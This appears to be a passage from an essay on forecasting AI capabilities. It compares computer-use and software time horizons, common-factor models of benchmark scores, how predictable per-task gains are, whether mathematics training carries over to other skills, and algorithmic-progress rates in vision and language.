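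The baseline, which extends the trend from the first year, also did better than an expert. Ho expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but that was too early, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* called 75.0% a record in early 2026. The baseline would have given August 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a software company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August 2026. The match is partly luck, because the early scores come from the original benchmark and the later ones from a verified version, for which the developer, XLANG Lab, fixed more than 300 problems.

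### Whether the gap has held

In early 2026 the gap between software and computer use was still about as wide as in 2025. GPT-5.4's 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 8 minutes, again using a slope of 0.77. METR estimated a software horizon of just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 7 hours excluding publicly available tasks. The software horizon was therefore 50 to 90 times as long, within Kwa's range of 40 to 100. This supports the claim that the two fields were growing at similar rates.

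The software figure is uncertain, however. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. For the rest, METR relied on estimates of how long a person would need. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Failures on very easy tasks also distort the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the curve became steeper and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

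Computer use may have started to catch up since then. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 completed 39.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Another company, Steel, lists 31.4% for the same model in its compilation *OSWorld 2.0*, from a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. These scores imply horizons of about 55 and 35 minutes, compared with a forecast of about 16 minutes for the summer of 2026. But the developers changed the tasks and grading in August, so some of the improvement may come from those changes.

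The current size of the gap is unknown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. METR still reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons to vary across fields by several orders of magnitude.

### One score behind many

If a common cause drives progress on all these benchmarks, their growth rates should be similar. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for such a cause in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of about 100 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the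 most variation between models. One such sum accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%.

Within a family of models built in the same way, these combined scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. After fitting the relationship on weaker models, Ruan and colleagues could also use the scores to predict how well stronger models would do on more complex tasks, including tasks where a model acts as an agent. This is good evidence that language models' skills have a lot in common.

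Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number on a similar principle. It gives each model an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, then chooses the values that best fit

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common.

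*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), a later analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, examined how models differ after accounting for general ability. The main remaining pattern separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind, hence the title. Companies evidently have some choice about which skills to develop, and a single score doesn't show those choices.

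If one ability really did drive everything, the index would give a simple formula for lags. When ability rises by $g$ points a year, the time between reaching 50% on an easier benchmark and on a harder one is

$$\frac{D_2 - D_1}{g}.$$

If the harder of two benchmarks requires 15 more points of ability and ability grows by 10 points a year (both figures are invented), success on it comes 18 months later. The lag arises because the harder benchmark needs more of the same ability; success on the easier one doesn't cause success on the harder one.

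### Correlation between models

A strong correlation between two skills across models doesn't show that the skills will advance together. Suppose model A scores 40% in both mathematics and vision, and model B scores 60% in both. The next year, a new training method raises both models' mathematics scores by 30 points, to 70% and 90%, but their vision scores rise by only two points. The correlation is perfect in both years because the model that is better at mathematics is also better at vision. Someone who used that correlation to forecast vision from the gain in mathematics would have expected a 30-point improvement instead of the actual two points.

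Results collected over several years don't solve this, because most scores rise over time, and series that rise over time correlate even when they are unrelated. The analyses also cover skills that language models already have and mostly leave out robots and driverless cars, so a common factor among written tests is little help in predicting when either will progress.

The formula for lags is also hard to use in practice, because $D_2$ is unknown for a new benchmark until at least one model has a score on it. Opus 4.8's ability was well established when XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, but the difficulty of the new tasks could not be determined from its other scores. The time humans need for the tasks gives a rough estimate of difficulty. A 48-fold increase in that time would have lowered a score of 83.5% to about 10% with a slope of 1, or about 42% with a slope of 0.5. The actual score was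 20.6%. A forecaster could have predicted a large drop, but the range is wide enough to shift a forecast date by many months.

Developers may not know what a task involves until they have solved part of it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on forecasting AI, gives the example of self-driving cars. A car has to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can get far enough to encounter fire crews. Estimates of the remaining work can therefore grow while the technology improves. OSWorld shows the same pattern, since most failures in the new version involve things that two-minute tasks hardly tested.

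### Predicting the next gain

A common factor predicts average scores better than individual ones. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (May 2022), Alyssa Vance used tasks from two large collections of language tests to check whether the tasks that improved most from one model to the next also improved most in the following step. For Google's PaLM, she compared the gains from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters with the gains from 62 billion to 540 billion. The correlation was close to zero, and other series of models gave the same result.

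Vance found that a task's last gain was a poor guide to its next one, though she had expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step and hard ones to improve slowly. Her result makes cross-field forecasting look less promising, because a gain in another field is unlikely to be a better guide.

However, the test makes gains look less predictable than they are. The middle model's score counts towards both gains, with opposite signs. If that model happens to do too well on a task, the first gain looks too large and the next one too small. Let the true gains have variance $\tau^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and let each score have an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the observed gains is

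$$\rho\,\tau^2 - \sigma^2.$$

If the true correlation were 0.5, errors with half the variance of the true gains would reduce the observed correlation to zero. Tasks with scores near 100% also can't repeat a large gain. Vance's finding is therefore good evidence against extrapolating progress on one task from two models, but weaker evidence that progress on tasks is truly random.

### What mathematics training does for other skills

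A more direct way to test for a link is to improve one skill and measure the others. One of the unknowns listed in *Some open questions of AI forecasting* (Sevilla, 2024) is how much training on one kind of task, such as physics questions, improves performance on another, such as biology questions.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry those gains over to other fields.

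The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and the other was reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers. Both methods improved its mathematics. The version trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the version trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost general skills.

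A higher mathematics score can therefore go with better or worse results elsewhere, depending on how the developer achieved it, and a forecaster who knows only the score can't tell which to expect. The experiment used one model of moderate size, while large developers train on many subjects at once, so the result doesn't show how much their mathematics work helps other skills. It suggests that forecasters should find out what method produced a breakthrough before they assume that it will spread to other skills.

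### Algorithmic progress in vision and language

Researchers have also compared how fast algorithms improve in different fields, usually by how long the computing needed for a fixed level of performance takes to halve. For image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated a halving time of 16 months in 2020, and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated nine months from ImageNet results, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14.

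Eight and nine months look like the same rate, which would fit a common cause such as a shared pool of researchers and ideas. Sevilla also noticed that hardware and software had made comparable contributions in language, as they had in vision. In language, hardware contributed a factor of about $10^{6.5}$ and software about $10^{5}$. He called this a coincidence that somebody should explain or dispel.

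The intervals are too wide to show that the rates match. Over ten years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about a billion if it halved every 4 months, but by a factor of 28 if it halved every 25 months. The estimate for vision also changed from 16 months to 9 within two years because researchers used a different method.

Later work revised the account of progress in language too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that language algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect. Even after adding results from other studies, they could explain less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Sevilla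 had asked in January 2024 how inaccurate it was to assume that an innovation saves the same share of computing at every scale.

Published estimates suggest that algorithms in vision and language improved at about the same speed throughout the 2010s, but language got its equivalent of AlexNet about six years later. Even if the rates were equal, they couldn't be used to predict when a breakthrough would come, because they measure reductions in the computing needed. Language also had no single rate to compare with the rate in vision, because a laboratory with a small budget gained much less from the same ideas than one with a large budget.
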